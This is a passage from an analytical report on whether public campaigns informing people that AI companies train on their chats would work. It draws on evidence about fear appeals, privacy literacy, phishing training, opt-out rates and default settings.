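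Meta's use of European posts is the best-documented case outside chatbots. In May 2025 Meta began training AI on adult users' public posts, comments, photos and videos, including old ones. The privacy organisation noyb, which had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action, commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. In noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), 73% had heard of the plans and 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI.

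Meta's own notices reached far fewer people. About 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Most others who knew of the plans had presumably heard about them from the news or friends, which is encouraging for efforts to inform people through mass media. noyb suggests that companies whose plans get less coverage would reach fewer people.

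The survey has clear limits as evidence about Europe. noyb applied the German result to 274 million people and estimated that at least 68 million EU users had never heard of the change. Germans may follow data protection news more closely than others, and if so, the true number is higher. The estimate is also imprecise, since 27% of 274 million is 74 million, not 68 million.

More importantly, the 73% measures recognition. A test could go further by asking whether objecting today removes someone's old posts from a model that Meta has already trained. Many people who had heard of the plans might well wrongly say yes. The Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explains that Meta uses past posts, and that an objection affects only future training because nobody can currently remove the influence of data from a trained model.

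Evidence on chatbots in group chats also points to partial knowledge. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study in which many participants underestimated how much data such chatbots can access, especially deleted messages and metadata, such as when people write and to whom. These participants knew the chatbots were there but not how much they could access, which would have helped them decide what to write.

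### Who learns most

In 1970, communication researchers proposed that when the media circulate more information, better-educated and wealthier people absorb it faster, so the knowledge gap between them and everyone else tends to grow. Under this "knowledge-gap hypothesis", better-educated and wealthier people learn faster because they already know more about the subject, find the message easier to follow, and use more sources of information. Privacy researchers sometimes use the same name for a different idea, that people worry about their privacy but don't know enough to act on their worries.

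The 2024 Eurobarometer poll shows large differences by education, which it measures by the age at which people finished studying:

| Age at the end of education | Had heard of the GDPR | Had heard of a data protection authority | Had heard of EU law on work-life balance, including paternity leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or younger | 54% | 48% | 57% |
| 16 to 19 | 69% | 65% | 67% |
| 20 or older | 83% | 78% | 78% |

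The gap between the top and bottom groups is 29 points for the GDPR and 21 points for the law that covers paternity leave, possibly because a right to time off with a baby is easier to grasp than rules on data processing. If so, a campaign that told people one concrete thing, such as how to stop a company from training on their chats, might leave a smaller gap than one that explained their data protection rights in general.

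Test scores also rise with education, which suggests that better-educated people are not just more willing to say they have heard of something. In Trepte and Masur's study, Germans with the Abitur, the school certificate needed for university, scored highest, and people who had left school without a qualification scored lowest. Turow and colleagues found that scores rose substantially with education and income, but that every group answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on average, so better-educated people need informing too.

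None of this proves that campaigns widen the gap. To test that, researchers would need to measure the same knowledge in each group before and after a campaign, and the published GDPR figures don't allow that comparison. In the 2019 poll, 53% of people who had studied until at least 20 said they knew what the GDPR was, against 36% of everyone, but the 2024 breakdown by education covers only whether people had heard of it. Gaps can also shrink, because once 83% of the best-educated have heard of a law, most of the remaining gains have to come from other people.

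Public knowledge of AI training is at a much earlier stage, when the gap between more and less educated people could easily grow. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of graduates and 25% of people who left school at 15 know about training before a campaign. If the campaign teaches a third of the graduates who did not know and a tenth of the early leavers who did not, knowledge rises to about 67% and 33%. Both groups know more, but the gap has grown from 25 points to 34. An evaluator who reported only the average would miss this. The wider gap matters most for the entitlement argument, because a person who left school at 15 has as much right as a graduate to know what companies do with her data.

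Age differences are less regular. In 2024, recognition of the GDPR was highest among people aged 25 to 39 (79%) and lowest among those aged 55 and over (65%), with 15- to 24-year-olds in between (71%). On the German test, people aged 20 to 50 did best, while under-18s averaged 9 correct answers out of 30 and people over 80 averaged 7. Young people evidently don't learn much about data rules from using apps.

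The way a message arrives can reverse the pattern. In noyb's survey, 48% of people over 60 remembered Meta informing them about AI training, compared with 21% of those aged 16 to 30. Older people may read more of the messages that companies send them. But such messages reach only account holders, and people who are offline know the least. In the 2024 poll, 39% of Europeans who never use the internet had heard of the GDPR, compared with 76% of those who go online every day.

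## How the wording and form of a warning change its effect

Two warnings can contain the same facts and have different effects because they frame those facts differently. Framing is how a message presents its facts, such as whether it describes a gain or a loss, which fact comes first, and whether the tone is alarming or calm. A regulator can check a campaign's content, such as a statement that a company trains its models on chats by default, against the facts. The framing is harder to check because two opposite frames can both be accurate.

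In a test that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, people choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One has a certain result, which half the participants read as "200 people will be saved" and the other half as "400 people will die". The other is a gamble, with a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a repeat of this test. On a scale from 1 (strongly for the certain result) to 6 (strongly for the gamble), the average was 2.85 when the certain result was worded as lives saved and 3.84 when it was worded as deaths. A later round gave almost the same averages.

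The two groups chose differently although they had the same information. A campaign could likewise get more people to change a setting by framing its message more effectively, without teaching them anything more. That would support the safety argument for a campaign but not the entitlement argument.

Tone also affects how people receive a message. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment with news articles about robots that work alongside people. Readers rated the positive articles more favourably than the negative ones, and the difference was largest in their emotional reactions.

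### Why a threat needs a way out

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing the harm they will suffer if they ignore its advice. The most widely used theory of how fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. It describes the following steps:

1. People judge the threat. They consider how serious the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems small, they ignore the message.
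2. If the threat seems large enough, they judge the recommended action. They consider whether it would work (response efficacy) and whether they could do it (self-efficacy).
3. If they think they can do it and that it would work, they try to control the danger by acting.
4. Otherwise they try to control their fear instead, and their behaviour does not change.

*Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives an example of the last step. Drivers who do not believe they can stop texting may persuade themselves that they can text safely. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes other ways of controlling fear, including avoiding the subject, playing down the threat and rejecting the message.

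*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the main meta-analysis of frightening messages, pooled experiments from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants in 248 separate samples. The experiments compared a frightening message with a milder one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined was 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29, or an r of about .14).

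| Message or audience | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message says that the action works or that people can do it | .43 | .31 to .55 | 92 |
| Message says neither | .21 | .13 to .29 | 154 |
| Message asks for a one-time action | .43 | .30 to .56 | 82 |
| Message asks for a repeated action | .21 | .14 to .29 | 166 |
| Message stresses only severity | .23 | .13 to .33 | 125 |
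| Message stresses only susceptibility | .43 | .08 to .79 | 20 |
| University students | .34 | .24 to .43 | 145 |
| General population | .14 | .00 to .29 | 45 |

The results support a weaker version of the theory. Messages that didn't reassure people about the action had about half the effect of messages that did, but they still worked on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones.

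The last row matters most for regulators. The average effect in the general population was less than half that in students, although the intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. All these studies were also experiments, whereas viewers at home can ignore a message. The comparisons between kinds of message are weaker evidence than the overall average, because the studies of reassuring messages may have differed from the others in other ways.

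Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked separately at telling people that an action works and telling them that they can do it. Across 158 comparisons, the average effect was .35 when the message said that the action works and .18 when it did not. Telling people that they could do it made almost no difference (.29 with the statement, .31 without). This second finding is much less certain, because only one of the 84 papers had varied that statement on its own. It also applies only to telling people that an action is easy, not to making it easier.

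Researchers still disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the dispute back to at least the 1960s, and *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* describes an emerging consensus against them. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared frightening messages with milder ones or none, whereas a review that the critics cite found that messages designed to build confidence in the action did more good than frightening ones. Both sides can be right, because a frightening message may be better than nothing and still worse than a clear explanation of what to do. The critics' comparison is more useful to a regulator that has already decided to run a campaign and must choose its content.

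Evidence on behaviour is also scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports that fear appeals generally had favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference.

### Two messages about chatbot data

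Suppose a regulator is choosing between two advertisements. The first contains only a threat:

> Unless you have changed a setting, OpenAI may train its AI on what you tell ChatGPT. Things you type today could turn up in an answer to a stranger.

The second contains the same text and adds:

> You can keep your new ChatGPT chats out of training by switching off "Improve the model for everyone" under Settings > Data controls.

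A man who has asked ChatGPT for advice about his debts may find the first advertisement worrying, but it gives him nothing to do about the risk. According to the theory, he may then decide that nobody could be interested in his debts, or that companies have everyone's data anyway. The second advertisement gives him a one-time action, the kind that fear appeals promote best. If Bigsby and Albarracín are right, its most important sentence is the last one, because it tells him that the action works. An advertising agency short of time might well cut that sentence and keep the instructions.

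If 10% of the audience had already opted out and the averages of .21 and .43 carried over fully to behaviour, the first advertisement would add about 6 percentage points to the opt-out rate and the second about 13. Both figures are surely too high for a real campaign, since many people would not see the advertisement and many who meant to change the setting would forget. The ratio between them is more informative, although nobody seems to have tested such a pair of messages on chatbot users.

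The sentence that makes the second advertisement persuasive is not quite true, because it leaves out conversations in which the user rates a reply. The regulator could add "unless you rate a reply", but statements that cast doubt on whether an action works may weaken a message. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of .23 for fear appeals that did this, for example by pointing out that people can catch HIV even if they use a condom. That is lower than for messages that said the action works, but the estimate comes from only 17 comparisons. A regulator should probably include the exception anyway, because its purpose is to inform people, and those who discovered the exception later might distrust the rest of the campaign.

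The recommended action also has to address the threat in the advertisement. If the threat is that OpenAI's staff may read chats, switching off training would not remove it. The honest advice would be to avoid typing secrets, but that is harder to promote.

No advertisement can truthfully promise non-users that objecting to the use of their data will work. The theory therefore favours calmly telling them what companies probably collected and how to object, since an alarming message would give them little reason to do anything except ignore it.

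### Experiments with warnings about privacy and AI

Warnings about data leaks are usually vague because nobody knows how likely a leak is. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used an online experiment with 610 people to test whether this vagueness matters. Participants shopped in an imitation online store, where they could choose a standard basket worth 20 coins or an AI-personalised one worth 35. To get the personalised basket, they had to let the AI use either their answers about preferences, such as their attitude to risk, or their gender, age and income.

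In four of the six groups, the data could leak to a pricing algorithm that would charge 30 coins more for a later purchase. In the other two, the same surcharge depended on a random draw rather than a leak. Half the groups knew that the chance of the surcharge was 30%. The others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

When people knew the probability, about half chose personalisation, whether or not a leak was possible. When they did not know it, 56% chose personalisation in the group with the random draw, 42% in the group whose preferences could leak and 34% in the group whose personal details could leak. Uncertainty therefore put people off only when it was about a leak. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, since each group had only about 100 people.

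At a 30% chance of a surcharge, personalisation was worth 26 coins on average (35 − 0.3 × 30), compared with 20 for the standard basket. At 50%, the two were equal. People who refused personalisation did not necessarily make a mistake, since they may have disliked the idea of a leak. But the result suggests that the warning "your data could leak" may lead some people to avoid a service instead of changing a setting in it.

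Erlei and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which people preferred not to know how likely a privacy violation was when it was linked to a loss. When nobody knows the probability, a campaign can still describe what has happened. Saying that the March 2023 leak potentially affected 440 Italians gives people a better sense of scale than the word "could".

Precise numbers can also confuse people. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ye and colleagues (2026) showed 44 American Reddit users comic strips about characters who wanted to post something sensitive, such as a woman seeking advice about an ex-partner who was harassing her. In each strip, a tool estimated how many people the post could describe, which indicates how easily someone could identify the author. The last panel was empty, and each participant wrote what happened next in three strips, producing 132 stories.

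In 98 of the 132 stories, the characters became more aware of the risk, and in 63 of those 98 they also felt anxious or had other negative emotions. In 87 stories they edited the post to make it safer. In 25 they did not post, deleted what they had written or left Reddit. Some of them gave up because the tool's warning did not include any explanation of how to reduce the risk, as fear appeal theory would predict.

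One participant took an estimate that a post matched only 20 people to mean a 1-in-20 chance of being identified, and wrote a story in which the character felt relieved. But a post that fits only 20 people in the world nearly identifies its author. Krsek and colleagues tried five ways of presenting the estimate, including a meter and a simple rating of high, moderate or low, and participants did not clearly prefer any of them. The stories show what people expect such warnings to do, but not what those people would do with a post of their own.

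A clearer design can make information about AI risks easier to use. In *Atlas of AI Risks*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024) had 140 Americans explore the uses of facial recognition through one of two interactive displays, then write to policymakers about which uses to stop and which to approve. One display was a dashboard like those experts use. The other, the Atlas, introduced the subject as an illustrated story in five parts and listed the risks and benefits of each use, along with ways to reduce the risks.

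In the Atlas group, 53% agreed that the display had helped them understand both the risks and the benefits, compared with 32% in the dashboard group. The Atlas also scored 68 out of 100 for usability, against 50 for the dashboard. Both measures are participants' own ratings, and Bogucka and colleagues did not test what participants had learned. People spent longer on the Atlas, but twenty participants said it did not help those who already had strong opinions about facial recognition. The study supports pairing a short advertisement with a well-designed web page, but a web page reaches only people who decide to visit it.

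A warning's prominence also matters. *When information security depends on font size* reports an experiment in which nearly 1,500 people saw one of several security warnings or none. A visually prominent warning about a serious threat produced more fear and stronger intentions to act than an inconspicuous warning about a minor one. The effects were small, and the two warnings differed in both design and threat, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of prominence. The result is still a reason for an order to set a minimum type size, as the FTC did for Listerine.

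### Who delivers the message

A warning may work better if people trust its source. One experiment in the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this with a message encouraging women to check their health. The effect was .25 when the source was credible and .06 when it was not. But each version had only 134 women, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

AI companies start with little credibility. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026), which ran the poll with Bentley University, found that young adults had become more sceptical of businesses' use of AI in particular. People who distrust a company may still believe it when it says something unflattering about itself, since it has no reason to make that up. In the Listerine experiment, a correction from the company reduced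 false beliefs about as much as one from the FTC. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for warnings about AI data.

The company's name may matter less for the warning than for the promise that the opt-out works, because the company benefits if people believe the promise. A regulator could help by checking the promise and then putting its own name to it. The Garante understandably refused to let OpenAI use its logo in 2023, since it had not approved the text, but the logo on an approved text could have made the instructions more believable.

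### Whether warnings about AI reduce trust in accurate information

Warnings can make people doubt things that are true. The best evidence comes from labels that identify a text or picture as AI-generated. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, whether or not people had already suspected it. In another experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings less beautiful and less meaningful when they were labelled as AI-made.

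*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that readers rated news headlines with an AI label as less accurate than headlines by people, even when the headlines were correct. The paper suggests that readers took the label to mean that no person had checked the text. If so, they inferred something that was not on the label, and people could do the same with a warning about data. Someone who hears that a company trains its AI on chats may conclude that its staff read all of them, or that its chatbot's answers are unreliable.

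This kind of doubt may not spread far. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which some people saw an article about a public policy proposal with an AI label and others saw it without one. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited effects on other outcomes, such as interest in the policy, support for it or general concern about misinformation. By analogy, a campaign about training would probably have little effect on people's trust in AI answers in general. But nobody seems to have tested this, and a campaign repeats its message many times, whereas these participants saw one label.

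Labels can also make people trust unlabelled content too much, because they assume that a person wrote it. Similarly, campaigns that name only one company may make people trust other companies too much. Campaigns can reduce this risk by adding one sentence, for example that most large chatbot companies also train on chats unless the user objects.

### Whether people are already alarmed enough

One objection to such campaigns is that the public is already worried about AI, so another warning would add little. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

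The result doesn't depend on Pew's wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them, although fewer people answered positively when the survey offered a middle option. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a poll in which 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% expected a positive one. These figures are American, and Italians may feel differently.

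The objection is strong against campaigns that rely on alarm. If very frightening messages work no better than moderately frightening ones, frightening people who are already worried does little good. Repeated warnings can also have unintended effects, as they may have in the American anti-drug campaign.

But people can worry about AI without knowing what companies do with personal data. Most chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey did not know about training. The polls ask about AI's effects on daily life or on the country, and many people may have been thinking of something other than data, such as jobs. According to Semafor, nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

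A small study of chatbot users suggests that people can be unaware of how much personal data they share. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), participants used a panel that helped them remove personal details from their messages. Seven said the study had made them think more about privacy or be more careful. One participant had never considered how much data they were giving chatbots until they had to censor it.

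Many people probably already think that AI can do serious harm, but fewer realise that a default setting affects their own chats, and fewer still know how to change it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing only the severity of a harm had no clear effect on behaviour. A thirty-second advertisement would therefore do better to leave out the general dangers of AI and tell viewers that the setting is probably on in their account, how to switch it off and what that will change.

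## Whether people who know more protect their data

The fourth and fifth premises of the safety argument are that viewers who learn from an advertisement how to keep their chats out of AI training will change the setting, and that changing it will make them safer. Most of the evidence comes from studies of cookies, the small files websites use to recognise visitors, and of workplace email, because few researchers have observed what chatbot users do after they learn about data risks.

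### Surveys of knowledge and behaviour

*Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcılar, 2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants, and found that people with more privacy literacy use more protective measures. This doesn't show that the knowledge came first, because worrying about tracking may lead someone both to install a blocker and to read about privacy.

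In *Learning by doing oder doing by learning?*, Schäwel, Frener and colleagues followed 898 German internet users over time to test whether literacy leads people to protect their data or protecting data builds literacy. People with higher literacy went on to protect their data slightly more, but protecting their data did not significantly improve their literacy. This supports the fourth premise.

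A survey in Italy, where the Garante's campaign would have run, found the opposite. Respi, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Cynicism, Not Higher Literacy, Promotes Protective Behavior*, surveyed 3,156 internet users there. Better-educated people had higher privacy literacy, but people with higher literacy took fewer steps to protect themselves. Better-educated people were also less cynical, meaning less inclined to feel that protecting their privacy is pointless, and less cynical people took more steps. These results are also correlations, so they can't show that teaching Italians about privacy would lead them to protect themselves less. People who know a lot may have decided that the risks are tolerable.

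*When Knowledge Isn't Enough* (Annicchiarico, Daboss and colleagues, 2026), a smaller survey of young adults at a German university, found that literacy had no direct influence on behaviour, while attitudes to privacy predicted it moderately well. Together, the surveys suggest that knowledge sometimes helps a little, but that regulators can't count on it.

Nearly all of these findings rely on people's own accounts of what they do, which can be wrong even when they have no reason to lie. *I'm Not for Sale* (Boutet and Morel, 2025) surveyed 99 French engineering students and found that about 54% underestimated how many apps they had given access to their data. *Measuring Privacy Behavior with Donated Data* (Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues) avoids this problem by asking members of a German survey panel to donate their Instagram records a week after they answer questions about their privacy behaviour.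 Chatbot users could donate their records in the same way.

### Experiments that taught people something

*Digital Nudging and Cookie Rejection* cites *No to cookies* (2021) as evidence that information about cookies does not significantly increase people's willingness to reject them. Participants who learned technical and legal facts came to see data collection as less serious and less likely to affect them, which indirectly made them less inclined to refuse cookies.

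One explanation is the "control paradox", in which people who know more feel more in control and so take more risks. But a person who learns what a cookie does may have good reason to worry less, and that would count as a success under the entitlement argument.

Boerman, Strycharz and Smit (2023), in *How Can We Increase Privacy Protection Behavior?*, tested three other lessons. They randomly assigned 1,000 Dutch adults to receive one of the lessons, a combination of them, or only a short introduction telling them that they should protect their privacy:

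- The threat lesson described three risks, such as companies using personal data to set individual prices.
- The training lesson showed, step by step, how to turn off personalised advertising, accept only necessary cookies and install a program that blocks trackers. Participants got praise and a digital badge after each part.
- The fatigue lesson acknowledged that people are tired of privacy issues, then presented the same three measures as simple and effective.

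Participants reported how often they did eleven things to protect their data, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (always). They answered again two weeks later, after a short reminder of the lesson, and two months later without a reminder.

Only the training had a lasting effect. Among people who received it, alone or with other lessons, the average score for blocking trackers rose from 2.15 to 2.77 after two weeks and was still 2.66 after two months. Among everyone else, it rose from 2.13 to 2.36 and stayed there. The training added about 0.3 points at two months, an effect of roughly r = .1, which is about twice the average effect of a health campaign on behaviour. A television campaign would probably not match that, because these participants sat at a computer and had to pass attention checks.

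The training also made people reject cookies more often, but this effect was gone after two months. People need to install a tracker blocker only once, whereas they see cookie notices on every new website. Health campaigns show the same difference between one-time acts and habits.

The threat lesson did not make people think that data collection was more serious or more likely to affect them. They already rated both highly, at about 5.6 and 6.1 out of 7. The lesson immediately raised their intention to block trackers, to 3.77 compared with 3.30 for people who did not see it, but their reported behaviour had not changed two weeks or two months later.

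### Concern without action

The "privacy paradox" is the observation that people say they worry about their privacy but do little to protect it. In *Insights From Panel Data*, a study of 928 people, participants considered data collection a severe problem but protected themselves only rarely or occasionally.

Privacy concern and behaviour are related, contrary to the strict form of the privacy paradox. Baruh and colleagues found that worried people were no less likely to use social networks, but that they used fewer online services, shared less and took more protective measures. Dienlin, Masur and Trepte (2021) interviewed 1,403 Germans three times, six months apart, and found that people who were more concerned than others shared slightly less. *Taking Stock of Social Media Privacy*, which combines 79 studies with 51,086 respondents, links both concern and a feeling of control to protective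 behaviour. It is unclear why the relationship between concern and behaviour is so weak.

People who don't protect their data may care less than they say, find protection too much trouble, or have concluded that nothing they do will help. The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow call this last reason digital resignation. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Turow, Hennessy and Draper reported that 58% of American adults both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and had come to accept that they had little. People who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to be resigned. If this is also true of AI, a campaign that explains what companies collect without offering a convincing remedy could leave people better informed but less willing to act.

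Each explanation predicts something different. If people don't care much, making protection effortless should have little effect. If effort is the obstacle, many more people should protect themselves once doing so takes a single tap. If people are resigned, they should respond to good evidence that the protection works, and the most cynical should respond most.

Boerman and colleagues' fatigue lesson was meant to reduce resignation, but it didn't. Average fatigue was 3.82 out of 7 among people who received the lesson and 3.73 among those who did not, so the experiment can't show what people would do if they became less resigned. The averages also don't support Boerman and colleagues' conclusion that the lesson strengthened the training's short-term effect on rejecting cookies. After two weeks, the score for rejecting cookies had risen by 0.93 points with the training alone and by 0.79 with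 the training and the fatigue lesson.

### Privacy tools for AI users

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, a study of a privacy panel inside a chatbot, comes closest to observing real chat behaviour. Ten computer science students used an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and searching contracts. All ten had said beforehand that people could protect themselves by leaving out sensitive information. In the first session, without the panel, eight showed no sign of considering doing so and disclosed most of the sensitive details in the material.

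In the second session, the panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing details such as a name, an address or a social security number. Students could use it to delete each detail, make it vaguer or replace it with a false one. They now masked or withheld most of the sensitive information. Some still sent flagged details, often because they thought the chatbot needed them to give a good answer.

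The researchers observed this directly, so it is better evidence than a self-report. But the details were invented for the tasks, the panel always came in the second session, and no comparison group did both sessions without the panel. Some of the change could come from practice, though probably not most of it.

At least a week later, all ten students named masking details as a way to protect themselves, up from three before the study. Only one mentioned opting out of training, down from two, although the panel had a button for it. Only two had opened the panel's written explanations. The students seem to have remembered the technique they used and little else, which suggests that advertisements that only explain may not work well.

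*Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2026) reports a test of PRISMe, a browser extension that uses a language model to rate and explain a website's privacy policy. The 22 participants liked its clear overviews and the chance to ask questions, but the researchers did not set out to measure what participants did outside the laboratory. The model also sometimes made things up. When the researchers changed the system to rely on passages retrieved from the policy, it stopped making things up but could no longer answer some questions that went beyond the policy. A campaign that sent people to such a tool would need to check its answers.

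Boutet and Morel showed their students what location records reveal about a person's home, work and habits, and 47% then said they intended to reduce apps' access. The results of the Dutch threat lesson suggest that fewer actually did.

Nobody seems to have published a trial that informed ordinary chatbot users about data risks, then checked their settings or chats weeks later. *Does Transparency Matter in Opaque Product Markets?*, a trial registered for summer 2025, randomly varies whether people see information about privacy practices, but it covers websites rather than chatbots.

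### Cybersecurity campaigns and phishing training

Governments have spent years telling people to choose better passwords and distrust unexpected emails. Britain launched one such campaign, Cyber Streetwise, in 2014. In *Cyber Security Awareness Campaigns* (2019), Bada, Sasse and Nurse examined why such campaigns fail to change behaviour. They argue that frightening people is not enough and that people need advice they can follow.

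Employers have better data because they can send their staff fake phishing emails and count the clicks. These emails imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten rounds of fake emails to more than 19,500 employees. They randomly assigned those who clicked to one of several kinds of training or to none.

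Trained staff failed phishing tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. The content of the email mattered much more than training. About 2% of recipients clicked on a fake request to update a password, while about 31% clicked on a fake change to the holiday policy.

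The result was poor partly because people hardly looked at the training. Three-quarters of the time, they spent a minute or less on the page, and they often closed it at once. People who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click later, but staff who finish a lesson are probably more careful to begin with.

*Phishing in Organizations*, an earlier study by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months. It found that training shown after someone clicked on a phishing email did not help and may have made people more likely to fall for later ones. A button for reporting suspicious emails worked well, because a few alert employees could protect everyone else.

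These results are strong evidence because the researchers observed what people did at work over months instead of relying on what people remembered doing. They apply best to advice about not typing secrets into a chatbot, which people also have to remember while busy with something else. They apply less to changing a training setting, since nobody is trying to trick the user at that moment and she has to get it right only once.

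When a security measure needs setting up only once, companies can switch it on for people instead of relying on them to do it. Two-step verification requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, when someone logs in. Google had promoted it for years, but in 2018 one of its engineers said that fewer than 10% of active accounts used it. In 2021 Google began switching it on automatically. It reported in early 2022 that it had enrolled more than 150 million people and that break-ins to their accounts had fallen by half. These are Google's own figures, but the difference in take-up is too large to doubt.

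### How many people opt out

Neither OpenAI nor Meta seems to have published the share of users who have opted out of AI training. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 14.1% of regular users knew they could opt out. The share of regular users in Britain who had opted out by mid-2024 was probably not much higher, since people who had done so would presumably have known they could.

In other fields, the share of people who opt out ranges from almost nobody to a large part of the population. American internet users can opt out of targeted advertising through an industry programme called AdChoices. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, found that only 0.23% of the advertisements they studied were shown to people who had done so. When the FTC opened its Do Not Call register in 2003, Americans entered more than 10 million telephone numbers in the first four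 days. People who registered could expect unwanted calls to stop, a change they would notice. Training on chats has no effect that a user would notice, so opting out of it is more like opting out of targeted advertising.

A closer comparison comes from England, where the health service planned in 2021 to collect patients' records from family doctors for research and planning, and patients could opt out. After newspapers and campaigners publicised the plan, more than a million people opted out of wider sharing of their health data in June alone, about 2% of the population. The government postponed the scheme and later shelved it. That is about the response one would expect from a good information campaign, but here the opt-outs contributed to a change that affected everyone. A campaign can therefore make people safer even if few of them act, as long as those few worry the organisation collecting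 the data.

### What happens when the default changes

Until April 2021, iPhone apps could read an identifier that let advertisers follow people from one app to another, unless the user had found and turned on a setting to limit this. Apple then required each app to ask permission first. A year later the analytics company Flurry estimated that about a quarter of users worldwide allowed tracking. Other companies reported higher figures, partly because they counted only people who had seen the request. Meta told investors in February 2022 that it expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year.

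Most people who had never touched the old setting refused tracking once refusing took one tap. This is evidence against the idea that they don't care. It also suggests that resignation doesn't fully explain their earlier inaction, since people who thought every choice was useless would have no reason to prefer one button to the other. The effort the old setting required is a better explanation for much of it.

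Changing the default would probably keep many more users' data out of training than a campaign would. By the earlier estimate, an average campaign would raise the share of users who opt out from 10% to about 13%. If the company had to ask first and a quarter of users agreed, as with Apple, the other 75% would be excluded from training. The true share could differ considerably, because people may feel differently about chatbots and advertisers. noyb's survey suggests that far fewer than a quarter of German users would agree at Meta.

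A company that has to ask for consent can still influence the answer through the design of its notice. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) describes field experiments with real cookie notices on a German website. In one experiment, 36,530 visitors saw notices that differed in how many choices they offered and whether any were preselected. Emphasising or preselecting an option strongly affected what visitors chose. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to cookies from other companies if nothing was preselected and each purpose needed separate consent.

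When Anthropic began training on consumer chats in 2025, it asked existing users to choose whether to allow it. TechCrunch reported that the switch in the pop-up window was already on and sat below a much larger "Accept" button. Many people probably pressed the button without making a decision about training.

Defaults can also protect people less than they appear to. Kollnig and colleagues, in *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after Apple's change and found that most still contained tracking software. Some apps generated a substitute identifier from details of the phone. A regulator that changes a default still has to check that companies obey it.

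### Whether mandated disclosure can work

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, think that ordering companies to inform people almost always fails. Their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) covers fields from mortgages to medical consent. They argue that lawmakers like disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people, so they order more of it whenever something goes wrong. The disclosures then fail at several points:

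- Companies have little reason to write them well, and the facts are often too complicated to state briefly.
- Most people don't read them, and many who do can't understand or use them.
- Each disclosure competes with all the others, so even a good one gets little attention.

They argue that simpler wording does not solve the problem, because a short text about a complicated subject leaves out things that matter. They add that disclosure can do harm if it lets lawmakers avoid more effective rules.

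Much of this applies to AI companies' privacy policies, but it applies less well to a campaign that uses regulator-approved text and reaches people who were not looking for it. Even so, a campaign adds to the warnings people already get, and a short message has to omit a lot, such as the exceptions to ChatGPT's opt-out.

The best answer to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is an earlier book, *Full Disclosure* (2007), in which Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure laws. They found that some work, when the information becomes part of a decision people already make. A customer who sees a poor hygiene grade in a restaurant window can go elsewhere, and the owner notices and cleans the kitchen. The law succeeds only if customers use the information and the company changes its conduct in response.

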